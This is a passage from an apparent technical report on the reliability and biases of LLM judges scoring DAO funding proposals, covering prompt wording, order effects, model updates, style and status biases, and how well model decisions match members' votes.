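Worked examples add other proposals to the prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that ten examples hardly changed consistency between runs, but examples can still change how high the scores are. Xie and Alanwar cite research from 2021 in which examples pulled models towards the most common and most recent labels, and research from 2026 in which judges anchored on scores they were shown. If four of a DAO's five examples are rejections, its judge may score every proposal more strictly. Jia and colleagues found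 that more detailed score descriptions made one judge more consistent, but a description that requires more for a 70 will presumably also lower the scores.

A sentence such as "we fund about 20% of requests" might have a similar effect. The DAO would have to score old proposals with and without the sentence to measure how much it changes the judge's scores. If the DAO wants to fund 20% of requests, it can more simply leave the sentence out, rank the requests and fund the top fifth.

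### Order effects on human ballots

Human voters may respond to order too. Across the Snapshot proposals that Balietti and colleagues analysed, the choice listed first received 70% of the voting power on average. Much of this has other explanations, since the first choice is often the one that approves the proposal and the one its author votes for. When choices were otherwise similar, the first received 7.7 percentage points more voting power than the second, and approving choices received 27.1 points more than others. The order of choices was not randomised, so even the 7.7-point difference may not be an effect of position.

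The order of the choices seems to matter more when combined with the author's support. After removing the author's tokens, the researchers found that author-backed choices had an advantage of 42.4 points when listed first and 17.6 points when listed further down.

With a model, the DAO can reverse the order and run it again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this with pairs of chatbot answers, and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts changed. That is large enough to matter, though it isn't comparable with the 7.7 points, which measure a share of voting power.

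Balietti and colleagues used models only to label text, sorting ballot choices into approving, rejecting, abstaining and other. They didn't have models vote in place of people, because a model's own sensitivity to order could then be mistaken for evidence about voters. They checked the labels against keyword rules and human raters, and the results depended on the model even for this simple task. Agreement with the keyword rules, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for Llama 3.1 but 0.36 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded, though the two models didn't label exactly the same choices.

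The system built by Capponi and colleagues reads the ballot, presumably with the choices in the order the proposer wrote them. A DAO using such a system should run it with the choices in both orders and send the proposal to members if the answer changes.

### Separating the effect of wording from noise

Repeated runs of one prompt can't show how much the wording matters. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains that a judge's errors under a single prompt merge with real differences between the texts. To separate them, the DAO has to score the same proposals under several wordings, with at least two runs of each. The score of proposal $p$ under wording $w$ in run $r$ is then

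$$X_{pwr} = \mu + a_p + b_w + c_{pw} + e_{pwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $a_p$ is how far the proposal's average lies from it. $b_w$ is how much a wording raises or lowers every score, $c_{pw}$ is the extra effect that wording has on this proposal, and $e_{pwr}$ is noise between runs. This method is called generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to people and models that mark essays.

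For a ranking, $b_w$ drops out because it is the same for everyone. With $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ runs of each, the reliability of the ranking is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pw}^2/n_w + \sigma_e^2/(n_w n_r)}$$

Suppose the variance in scores is 100 between proposals, 25 for the interaction between proposal and wording, and 11 between runs. A single run has a reliability of 100/(100 + 25 + 11) = 0.74. Ten runs of the same prompt raise it to 100/(100 + 25 + 1.1) = 0.79, and no number of runs would raise it above 0.80. Ten runs split evenly across five wordings give 100/(100 + 5 + 1.1) = 0.94.

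For a fixed cut-off, the denominator also includes $\sigma_w^2/n_w$, the variance from wordings that raise or lower every proposal's score. The table sets $\sigma_w^2$ to 16. Its last column gives the chance that a proposal with a true average of 64 falls below a cut-off of 60, if the errors follow a bell curve and the DAO picks its wordings at random.

| Design | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a cut-off | Chance of wrong rejection |
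|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 0.74 | 0.66 | 29% |
| 10 runs of 1 wording | 0.79 | 0.70 | 27% |
| 2 runs of each of 5 wordings | 0.94 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1 run of each of 10 wordings | 0.97 | 0.95 | 4% |

A DAO that used only one wording would not notice the problem. It would count the interaction as a difference between proposals, and the reliability formula for repeated runs would give 125/136 = 0.92 for one run and 0.99 for ten.

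These variances are invented, and the real ones may be smaller. *Knowledge without Wisdom* compared a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitated the use of retrieved documents, and found that the choice of prompt accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources. A DAO could measure its own variances on perhaps 50 old proposals. It should use prompt wordings that members would accept as fair alternatives, since five near-copies would make the judge look more consistent than it is.

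### Replacing the model

Switching models can change the results even if the prompt stays the same. Li and Ding had three models judge the same 30 proposals in the same orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 68.6% on average, GPT-5.4-mini 67.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. An organisation that switched from Gemini to Haiku would approve about a sixth fewer of these proposals.

In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues examined what a change in score shows when the judge model has changed too. The new judge may be more accurate, differently biased or worse at this kind of material, or the software may parse its answers differently. They compared Qwen3 models of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The table gives the share of judgements that matched the reference labels.

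| Test | Qwen3, smallest | Qwen3, largest | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs of answers designed to mislead judges) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (pairs on broad topics) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

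Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter one brought a reliable gain, but only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No other step between models, including the MiniMax updates, brought a reliable gain. No judge came first on all four tests, so a DAO can't choose a model from a general leaderboard and assume it will suit funding requests. More accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the order changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts on LLMBar and 12–15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts.

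The audit covers few model families and no funding proposals, and the MiniMax releases differ in ways the researchers couldn't control. The surrounding software can also affect results. In the audit's two-model debate experiment, the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. The researchers hadn't kept the raw answers, so they couldn't tell how often this happened. If a DAO's software turns unreadable answers into zeros, a new model that formats its answers in a way the software can't read will appear stricter.

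### Testing an update on old proposals

A model can change without the DAO deciding to change it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the names "Sonnet" and "Opus" selected later models in an agent program than the ones they had tested through a direct connection. The program also affected consistency when the model stayed the same. Haiku 4.5 handled items there in batches of fifty, and its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

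A DAO can check whether a new prompt or model changes the scores by keeping a fixed set of proposals it has already scored. It stores the texts, the exact prompt, the settings and the raw answers, and scores the set again whenever the prompt, model or settings change. Because the proposals are the same, a difference in scores can't come from better or worse applicants.

Suppose the DAO rescores 200 old proposals after an update to the judge, and 14 that used to pass now fail, while 4 that used to fail now pass. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare judges, is based only on these 18 changes. If the update had made the judge neither stricter nor more lenient, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. The new judge is therefore probably stricter.

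If the split were 9 to 9, the test would find no difference in approval rate, even though 18 decisions had changed. The DAO should also compare that count with the number of decisions that change between two runs of the old model. If two runs usually differ on 17 decisions, the update has probably done little. If they usually differ on 3, the new model produces different decisions on particular proposals even though its approval rate is the same.

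Scores are more informative than pass or fail. Suppose the DAO averages five runs per proposal before the update and five after, and a proposal's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 under either model. This noise alone would give the differences between the two averages a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5+5}$, or about 3.2. If the differences average −4 with a standard deviation of 6, the update has lowered scores by about 4 points. The spread left after removing the noise, $\sqrt{36-10}$ or about 5 points, comes from real changes in how the model scores individual proposals. The DAO can lower its cut-off by 4 points to offset the average drop, but changing the cut-off won't restore the old ranking.

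The test set should include many proposals near the cut-off, where a change in score can change the decision. It should also include recent proposals, since a new model may have been trained on older ones and their results. The same check works for changes to the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a prompt with reordered criteria as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test.

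### Who may choose the wording

Balietti and colleagues compare proposers on Snapshot to corporate managers, who gain power over a vote by deciding what is on the ballot. Whoever writes a judge's instructions has similar power over every proposal it scores. With the variances from the example above, the standard deviation of a proposal's long-run score across wordings is $\sqrt{16+25}$, or 6.4 points. An operator who tries five reasonable wordings and keeps the one that scores a favoured proposal highest raises its score by about 7 points on average.

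Requiring the same wording for every applicant doesn't remove this advantage. It cancels the part that raises all scores alike, but the interaction between wording and request remains, so choosing the best of five wordings would still lift the favoured request by about 6 points relative to the others. An operator can make the same selection without being dishonest, by editing the prompt when a score looks wrong and stopping when it looks right.

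The DAO can prevent most of this by fixing the wording before it accepts applications and applying any change only from the next round. Averaging scores over several approved wordings also reduces the influence of choosing any one of them. Members should decide what a criterion means, because that depends on what they want to fund. Staff can then decide whether "reasonable" or "proportionate" makes the judge apply that meaning better by testing both on past proposals that members have scored themselves. Before members approve a new prompt, they should see which past decisions it would have reversed.

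Publishing the prompt lets members check it, though it also lets applicants tailor their proposals to it. Hashes like Cybergov's could prove that nobody changed the prompt after the vote, but they wouldn't show how many other versions the operator had tried first.

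## Biases that favour some proposals regardless of merit

Applicants also make writing choices that can change a score. The two developers could describe the same fraud-warning tool in two pages or ten, boldly or cautiously, in their own English or a language model's. These choices bias a score if they change it without giving the judge any information relevant to the criterion, which can happen even when every applicant is honest.

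### Changing one feature at a time

The standard test is to write two versions of each proposal that differ in one feature, score both and average the differences in score. Suppose the DAO takes eight old requests and has an editor write a cautious and a confident version of each, with the same facts. It scores each version five times and averages the scores.

| Request | Cautious | Confident | Difference |
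|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 63 | +5 |
| 2 | 71 | 73 | +2 |
| 3 | 44 | 50 | +6 |
| 4 | 66 | 65 | −1 |
| 5 | 52 | 59 | +7 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | +3 |
| 7 | 75 | 76 | +1 |
| 8 | 57 | 62 | +5 |

The estimated bias is the average difference, 3.5 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.7, so the standard error of their average is $2.7/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.96. With only eight pairs, the 95% interval is wide, from 1.2 to 5.8 points. The judge very probably scores confident wording higher, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With a cut-off of 60, requests 1 and 8 pass only in their confident versions.

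Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the DAO had compared eight cautious requests with eight different confident ones, and the scores were spread as in the table, the standard error would have been about 4.6 points, larger than the effect.

### Confident wording

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues ran a large version of this test on scientific papers in *Style over Substance?* (2026). They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10, with 4.5 as the threshold for acceptance. The table gives the results for the three proprietary models.

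| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Random variation between runs changes decisions in both directions, so the gap between the last two columns is a better measure of bias than either column alone. The gap is about 18 percentage points for Claude and 5 for Gemini. Gemini's scores also varied much more between identical runs.

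The three open-weight models also preferred confidently worded versions. But two of them, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, gave nearly everything a score of about 7 or 8, so the wording almost never changed a decision. At that threshold, the bias would matter only to a DAO that ranked its requests.

The effect seems to be mostly a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six models scored them below the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. An applicant may therefore lose a lot by qualifying every claim, but loses little by writing plainly instead of confidently.

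It's debatable how much of this is bias. "The tool should catch most fraudulent tokens" is a weaker promise than "the tool will catch most fraudulent tokens", so a judge could reasonably score it lower on expected value. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep every claim's scope and evidence the same, and their automated checks found little change in content. The cautious versions scored lowest for factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, partly because the check responded to the hedges themselves. Removing hedging and boosting expressions raised the score to 0.935. Even if the judge reads the hedge correctly, it can't tell whether the bolder applicant has better evidence or just writes more confidently.

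### Length, and features that are partly relevant

The cleanest test of length bias adds text that contains no information. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless passage to chatbot answers from LLMBar. They measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different measure and another set of chatbot answers, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. It warns against assuming that this result holds for other tasks and rubrics.

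The direction of length bias also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred padded chatbot answers (+0.24 to +0.44). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12). When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, every judge correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

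The effect of length on scores is hard to isolate in real proposals because longer ones often contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes 2024 research arguing that longer answers are preferred mainly for that reason. Suppose the developers expand a 1,000-word request with a lump-sum budget into a 2,000-word request with a cost for each milestone, and the score rises from 58 to 69. To find out why, the DAO can write and score two more versions, one with the detailed budget in 1,000 words and one with the lump-sum budget padded to 2,000.

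| | 1,000 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum budget | 58 | 61 |
| Cost for each milestone | 67 | 69 |

Extra length adds 3 points with the lump-sum budget and 2 with the detailed one, or 2.5 on average. The detailed budget adds 9 points to the short version and 8 to the long one, or 8.5 on average. Most of the 11-point rise is therefore deserved. If the DAO had instead estimated the effect of length from past scores and subtracted it, without recording how detailed each budget was, it would have removed much of the credit for detailed budgets.

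### Text written by a language model

Self-preference means that a judge rates text from its own model more highly than the text deserves. A judge that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers, so Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, the self-preference is

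$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

The formula slightly exaggerates the effect. When the other seven judges move their own answers up, they push a given judge's answer down, which worsens the average rank they give it. If every judge moves its own answer up by $d$ places, the formula gives $8d/7$, so a result of 1.22 means a shift of about 1.07 places.

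Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for differences in quality, but not for differences in what models recommend. A model that recommends a certain treatment will also rank answers higher if they recommend it. This should matter less for funding requests, where the applicant supplies the plan and the model only helps to write it.

Judges also favour models from the same company or series. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older open-weight model families on chatbot answers, with no model judging its own text. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, the same difference of 7.6 percentage points. Simply comparing how a judge treats its own family and other families would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi neutral, because Yi's weaker answers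 hid its judge's preference.

Familiarity may explain much of a judge model's preference for text from its own family. On average, the judge assigned each piece of that text about twice the probability it assigned to text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the preference shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

Two experiments on scientific papers are closer to an applicant's situation. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of peer review, model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by models and 49% of those written by people. But these were different papers, so quality could account for some of the gap. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 papers, which raised their average review score by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase wasn't purely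 an effect of style, because some edits changed the substance and one of the four rewriting prompts asked for text to manipulate the reviewer. The result still suggests that the developers could lose points by writing the request themselves.

### Names and institutions

Researchers test for status bias by changing only the stated author of a text. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) did this with 252 ICLR papers and nine models that are now dated. Among papers the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored the same paper higher when it was attributed to a highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons, and higher when it was attributed to a lower-ranked one in 7.4%. Longer publication records and senior positions also raised scores.

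Llama 3.1 70B looked almost neutral on the same papers, with the highly ranked university ahead in 1.7% of comparisons and behind in 1.1%. But the model's expected scores, calculated from its probabilities, put that university ahead in 56.8% of comparisons and behind in 27.7%. A DAO that averages many runs is estimating the expected score, so it would pick up some of this hidden preference. The effect could be tiny, since even a 0.01-point difference counts as being ahead.

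Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, found that GPT-4o mini scored economics papers 0.39 points higher under the names of leading male economists than with no name. This difference was larger than the gap between papers from top-25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. All four models they tested favoured MIT and Harvard. But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no such effect in two other models. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, gave papers an average of 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones.

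When a team requests funding for a fraud-warning tool, its record is good evidence of whether it can build the tool, but not of whether traders need it. A DAO should therefore count the record under a criterion such as "ability to deliver" and treat any effect on the score for "protection of users" as bias.

### Language and dialect

*Style over Substance?* also compared versions of each paper with features typical of native and non-native English, and found no significant difference for any of the six models. The test could have detected one, because when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

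Their non-native versions were still grammatical, publication-quality English, which many applicants can't produce unaided. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared emails by real learners with versions rewritten by native speakers. Models rated the writers of the learners' versions as less competent and less warm, even though the models weren't told who the writers were.

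Writing in another language can raise or lower a proposal's score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) had models judge the same content in several languages and found gaps of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 10 points or more on a 100-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom.

### Political and cultural leanings

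Many studies have found that models give left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, confirmed this for 66 models, then asked nine leading ones to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, which are much like DAO proposals. The questionnaire results didn't predict the votes. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. However, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that models leaned left on parliamentary votes.

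A DAO's members may divide more over growth and decentralisation than over left and right, so the DAO would learn more from testing a model on paired versions of its own proposals. One version might fund a tool run by a company and the other the same tool run by volunteers, with the same budget and expected results.

A model's preference for applicants from certain countries may appear only when it has to choose between them. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan had models play a professor who receives emails asking for articles, data or a CV. Every model approved all the requests when they came one at a time, but when only one of two people could succeed, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, largely those from poorer countries. Two small models favoured the Global North. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias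 in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for dialect. A DAO that ranks requests should therefore test its model on choices between requests as well as on single requests.

### Leniency and unequal treatment

A judge can also be too generous or too harsh to everyone. On ICLR papers, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), people gave an average score of 4.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. An organisation can put GPT-5's scores on the human scale by matching both figures:

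$$s' = 4.3 + \frac{1.9}{1.0}\,(s - 6.8)$$

A 7.8 from GPT-5 becomes 6.2, and the ranking doesn't change.

The correction for leniency depends on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that Gemini, Qwen and Llama models overrated papers by up to 2.43 points, while GPT-5.4 underrated them. The correction may also need to vary with the quality of the proposal. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5-mini inflated the scores of weak papers but scored strong ones more like human reviewers did. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a model is lenient, because the proposals may be good. Balietti and colleagues point out that DAO members often screen and revise proposals before the formal vote.

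Recalibration can't correct a penalty that falls on only some applicants. Suppose two equally large groups submit equally good requests, whose fair scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The judge takes 6 points off every request from the second group. The table shows how many requests pass.

| Cut-off | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 27% |
| 57 | 62% | 38% |
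| 54 | 73% | 50% |

Lowering the cut-off lets in more of the second group, but also more of the first. If the DAO funds the top tenth of all requests instead, the second group gets only about a quarter of the grants.

The DAO could add 6 points to every request from the second group, but it would first have to know who belongs to that group and how large the penalty is. The gap between the groups' average scores doesn't show the size of the penalty, because the requests themselves may differ in quality. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) makes this point about English tests, where people with different first languages differ in proficiency and a program might also score them differently. Paired versions can measure the average penalty, but the penalty may vary between applicants, with one losing 12 points and another none.

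### What each remedy fixes

Hiding names prevents status bias if nothing else in the proposal identifies the applicant, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend it. It does little to reduce preferences that come from the text itself. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, judges preferred their own answers without seeing names, and labelling the answers reduced the preference by only 0.094 places. The Japanese emails also contained no identifying information. A DAO could have the judge score the plan without names, then separately score the team's record using a short list of past projects and whether they were finished.

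A standard form could reduce differences of length and style by giving every applicant the same questions and word limits. This remedy is plausible, but the experiments above don't test it. The form should ask applicants to express uncertainty in numbers, such as a likely cost with low and high estimates, so that careful applicants don't have to hedge in prose. However, a tight word limit would cut useful budget detail along with the padding.

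Using judges from different model families dilutes each judge's preference for text from its own family. Awuni and colleagues found that this preference added 6.7 points on average. If one judge in a panel of four adds that much, the panel's average score rises by about 1.7 points. Changing the mix of families altered 18.5% of the study's pairwise results, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. But even a balanced panel gives some advantage to applicants who used a model from one of its families over those who wrote their own proposals. Mixing families also doesn't help with biases that the judges share, such as the preference for confident wording that all six reviewers in *Style over Substance?* showed.

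La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, asks two experts to quickly review the proposals that a model scores lowest, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). It rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts also consider it weak. This protects applicants whom the model scores unfairly low, provided that the experts don't share its bias. The check doesn't catch proposals that the model scores too high, though these still go on to a full expert review.

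### Comparing models with people

Human reviewers are biased too, as defenders of LLM judges can fairly point out. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher wrote a finance paper together. Reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time when they saw only the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw only the other author's name. Reviewers also disagree with each other a great deal. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals.

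These figures don't show that a model would be fairer. Huber's experiment used one paper with an unusually famous author and measured rejections, while most of the tests on models measured scores on many papers. For a fair comparison, members and models would have to judge the same funding requests by the same criteria, with the same feature changed. Each member should see only one version of a request, since anyone who saw both would probably guess the purpose. The DAO could then compare how much the change affects the approval rate among members and among models.

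A test of the model against the DAO's members should also compare complete procedures, because one model's bias affects every request it scores, while the individual quirks of 100 members partly cancel out. A respect for famous names that members share does not cancel out. The model and the members also need the same information. If the model reads anonymous requests while members see who wrote them, the comparison will mostly measure the benefit of hiding names, which the DAO could perhaps get without a model.

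## How well model decisions match human decisions

The simplest way to compare a model with a DAO's members is to give it proposals they have already voted on and count how often the decisions match. Three studies have done this with votes from ten DAOs in total, and they report agreement from 52% to 97%. Much of that spread probably comes from how often each DAO approves proposals and how strict the model is, rather than how well the model judges.

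### The PowerDAO votes

Jansen and Verdot collected 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between December 2023 and September 2025. Three OpenAI models then made each decision again, using the weighted sum described earlier. Jansen and Verdot call the oldest model GPT-4-mini, which probably means GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini. The other two were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. OpenAI has since superseded all three.

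| | GPT-4-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts, DAO accepted | 56 | 32 | 24 |
| Model accepts, DAO rejected | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Model rejects, DAO accepted | 14 | 38 | 46 |
| Model rejects, DAO rejected | 12 | 24 | 29 |
| Agreement | 66.7% | 54.9% | 52.0% |

Jansen and Verdot don't compare these results with any simple rule, but their counts make it possible. PowerDAO accepted 70 of the 102 proposals, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with it 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the models did. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at 0.18 for GPT-4-mini, 0.17 for GPT-5-mini and 0.18 for GPT-5. With so few votes, each has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the test gives no evidence that one model matches PowerDAO's judgement better than another.

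The models differ mainly in strictness. GPT-4-mini accepted 76 proposals, GPT-5-mini 40 and GPT-5 27. GPT-5 accepted so few that its agreement with PowerDAO was almost certain to be low. Even if PowerDAO had accepted all 27, the two would have agreed on only 59 proposals, or 58%. Some current models may be just as strict, since two of the models in Barmettler's 2026 test voted no on more than 80% of Swiss referendums.

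GPT-5 accepted only 27 proposals, but those acceptances seem informative. PowerDAO had accepted 24 of the 27 (89%), compared with 69% of all proposals. GPT-5's rejections are much less informative. PowerDAO had rejected 29 of the 75 proposals that GPT-5 rejected (39%), compared with 31% of all proposals.

GPT-5 might also rank proposals reasonably well but accept too few of them. The QOC rule accepts a proposal when "yes" outscores "no", but a DAO could accept one whenever "yes" comes within, for example, 10 points of "no". It would have to choose that margin on one half of its old votes and test it on the other half, because a margin chosen and tested on the same 102 votes would look better than it is. Jansen and Verdot report only the decisions, so it isn't clear how much this would help.

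They also ran McNemar's test and found no significant difference between GPT-4-mini and PowerDAO (p = 0.30), but large differences between PowerDAO and the other two models. Because the test compares only approval rates, a program that accepted 70 proposals at random would also show no significant difference from PowerDAO, yet would agree with it only about 57% of the time.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

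Jansen and Verdot argue that the stricter models may still be preferable, because funding a bad proposal does more harm than refusing a good one. They count each wrong acceptance as ten wrong rejections:

$$c = d + 10a$$

Here $a$ is the number of proposals that the model accepted and the DAO had rejected, and $d$ is the number that the model rejected and the DAO had accepted. GPT-5 has the lowest error score of the three models, at 76. A program that rejected every proposal would make 70 wrong rejections and no wrong acceptances, for an error score of 70. Under the paper's own rule, PowerDAO would do better to reject every proposal than to use any of the three models.

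The result depends heavily on the ratio of ten. The last column of the table uses the published rule, and the other two columns apply milder rules to the same counts.

| | Errors cost the same | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 34 | 114 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46 | 78 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 61 | 76 |
| Accept everything | 32 | 160 | 320 |
| Reject everything | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong rejection, accepting every proposal does the least harm. Following GPT-5's decisions does the least harm when a wrong acceptance is between about 1.9 and 8 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and above 8, rejecting every proposal does less.

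The figure of 8 comes from GPT-5's acceptances, of which 24 were right and 3 wrong by PowerDAO's standard. In general, if a wrong acceptance costs $r$ wrong rejections, accepting a proposal is worthwhile only if the chance that it is a good one exceeds

$$\frac{r}{r+1}$$

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold is 91%, slightly above the 89% of GPT-5's acceptances that were right. Few organisations would refuse a grant because they were only 89% sure of it, so 10 to 1 is probably too strict for ordinary funding requests. It might be reasonable for a change to the code that controls the treasury, where one mistake could lose all the funds. Jansen and Verdot accept that the ratio is subjective and suggest that later work could vary it with the type of proposal, the risk or the amount requested.

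The rule also counts every disagreement with PowerDAO as a mistake by the model. If GPT-5 rejected a proposal that PowerDAO funded and the project then failed, GPT-5 still gets a one-point penalty.

### DAO-AI and lopsided votes

Capponi and colleagues report much higher agreement. In October 2025, they had GPT-4o mini choose an option on 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs, and its choice matched the result of the vote 92.5% of the time. They compare this with 76.6% for the average human voter, counting only people who had voted at least five times, and conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

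A program can easily agree with voting results more often than the average voter does. Suppose 100 proposals all pass, each with the support of 77% of voters. The average voter agrees with the result 77% of the time, while a program that always says yes agrees 100% of the time. Voters are also trying to express a view rather than predict the winner.

The same paper also reports human figures that are much closer to the agent's. Average agreement, weighted by tokens, was 91.2% for the agent and 90.8% for people. The paper also breaks agreement down by type of proposal.

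| Type of proposal | Number | Human voters | DAO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a protocol change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no protocol change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, calls for a protocol change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no protocol change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighting the four rows by the number of proposals gives about 88% for people, which leaves the agent ahead by 4 points instead of 16.

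About four-fifths of the agent's matches come from the first row. The 99% agreement there probably means nearly all of these proposals passed and the agent nearly always chose yes. DAO votes are often one-sided. Balietti and colleagues cite research on the lending DAO Compound in which the median proposal received 97.7% of votes in favour. Across the proposals in DAO-AI, the winning option received 94% of voting power on average.

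Capponi and colleagues don't report how many proposals passed, so the 92.5% agreement is hard to interpret. Suppose every vote were a plain yes or no. If the DAOs and the agent each approved 95% of proposals, kappa would be about 0.21, close to the PowerDAO results, and the agent would be nearly useless for telling good proposals from bad. If each approved 80%, kappa would be about 0.77, and the agent would be a fairly good predictor of votes.

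The best evidence of how well the agent matches human decisions comes from the 156 contested votes, where the winning option had no more than 60% of voting power. The agent matched the result in 54.2% of them. It matched 58.1% of the 118 votes with two options, but random guessing could plausibly do as well on a sample of that size. It matched 42.1% of the 38 votes with more than two options, where random guessing among three options would match 33%.

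Even this group may be unreliable. Its winning options averaged only 37.4% of the voting power, which is hard to explain when three-quarters of the votes had two main options. Abstentions could account for some of this. The group might also include proposals that won a majority but failed for lack of a quorum, which a judge could hardly predict from the text.

A DAO would most want a second opinion on close votes, but these make up less than 5% of the data. An agent could get every one of them wrong and still match human decisions about 90% of the time.

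### What the agent could have known about the result

In the main DAO-AI test, the agent had access to the running vote tally and was prompted to treat it as one piece of evidence and choose independently. Some of the inputs also seem to depend on the finished vote. For example, one measure of sudden jumps in support divides the largest jump by the winner's final total, which wouldn't be available to a judge advising on a live vote.

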